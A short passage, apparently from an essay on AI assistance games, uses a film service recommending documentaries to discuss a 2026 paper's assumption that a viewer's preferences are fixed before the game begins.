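A film service could do the same for the viewer who gave up on documentaries after a single bad one, by recommending a few more and watching what the viewer picks next. This assumes that the films reveal the viewer's taste without changing it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to differ from round to round and lets the assistant see the reward after each round, but it requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins. The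 paper proves that there are fundamental limits to what an assistant can learn without this restriction, which might fail to hold if the recommended documentaries gave the viewer a taste for them.
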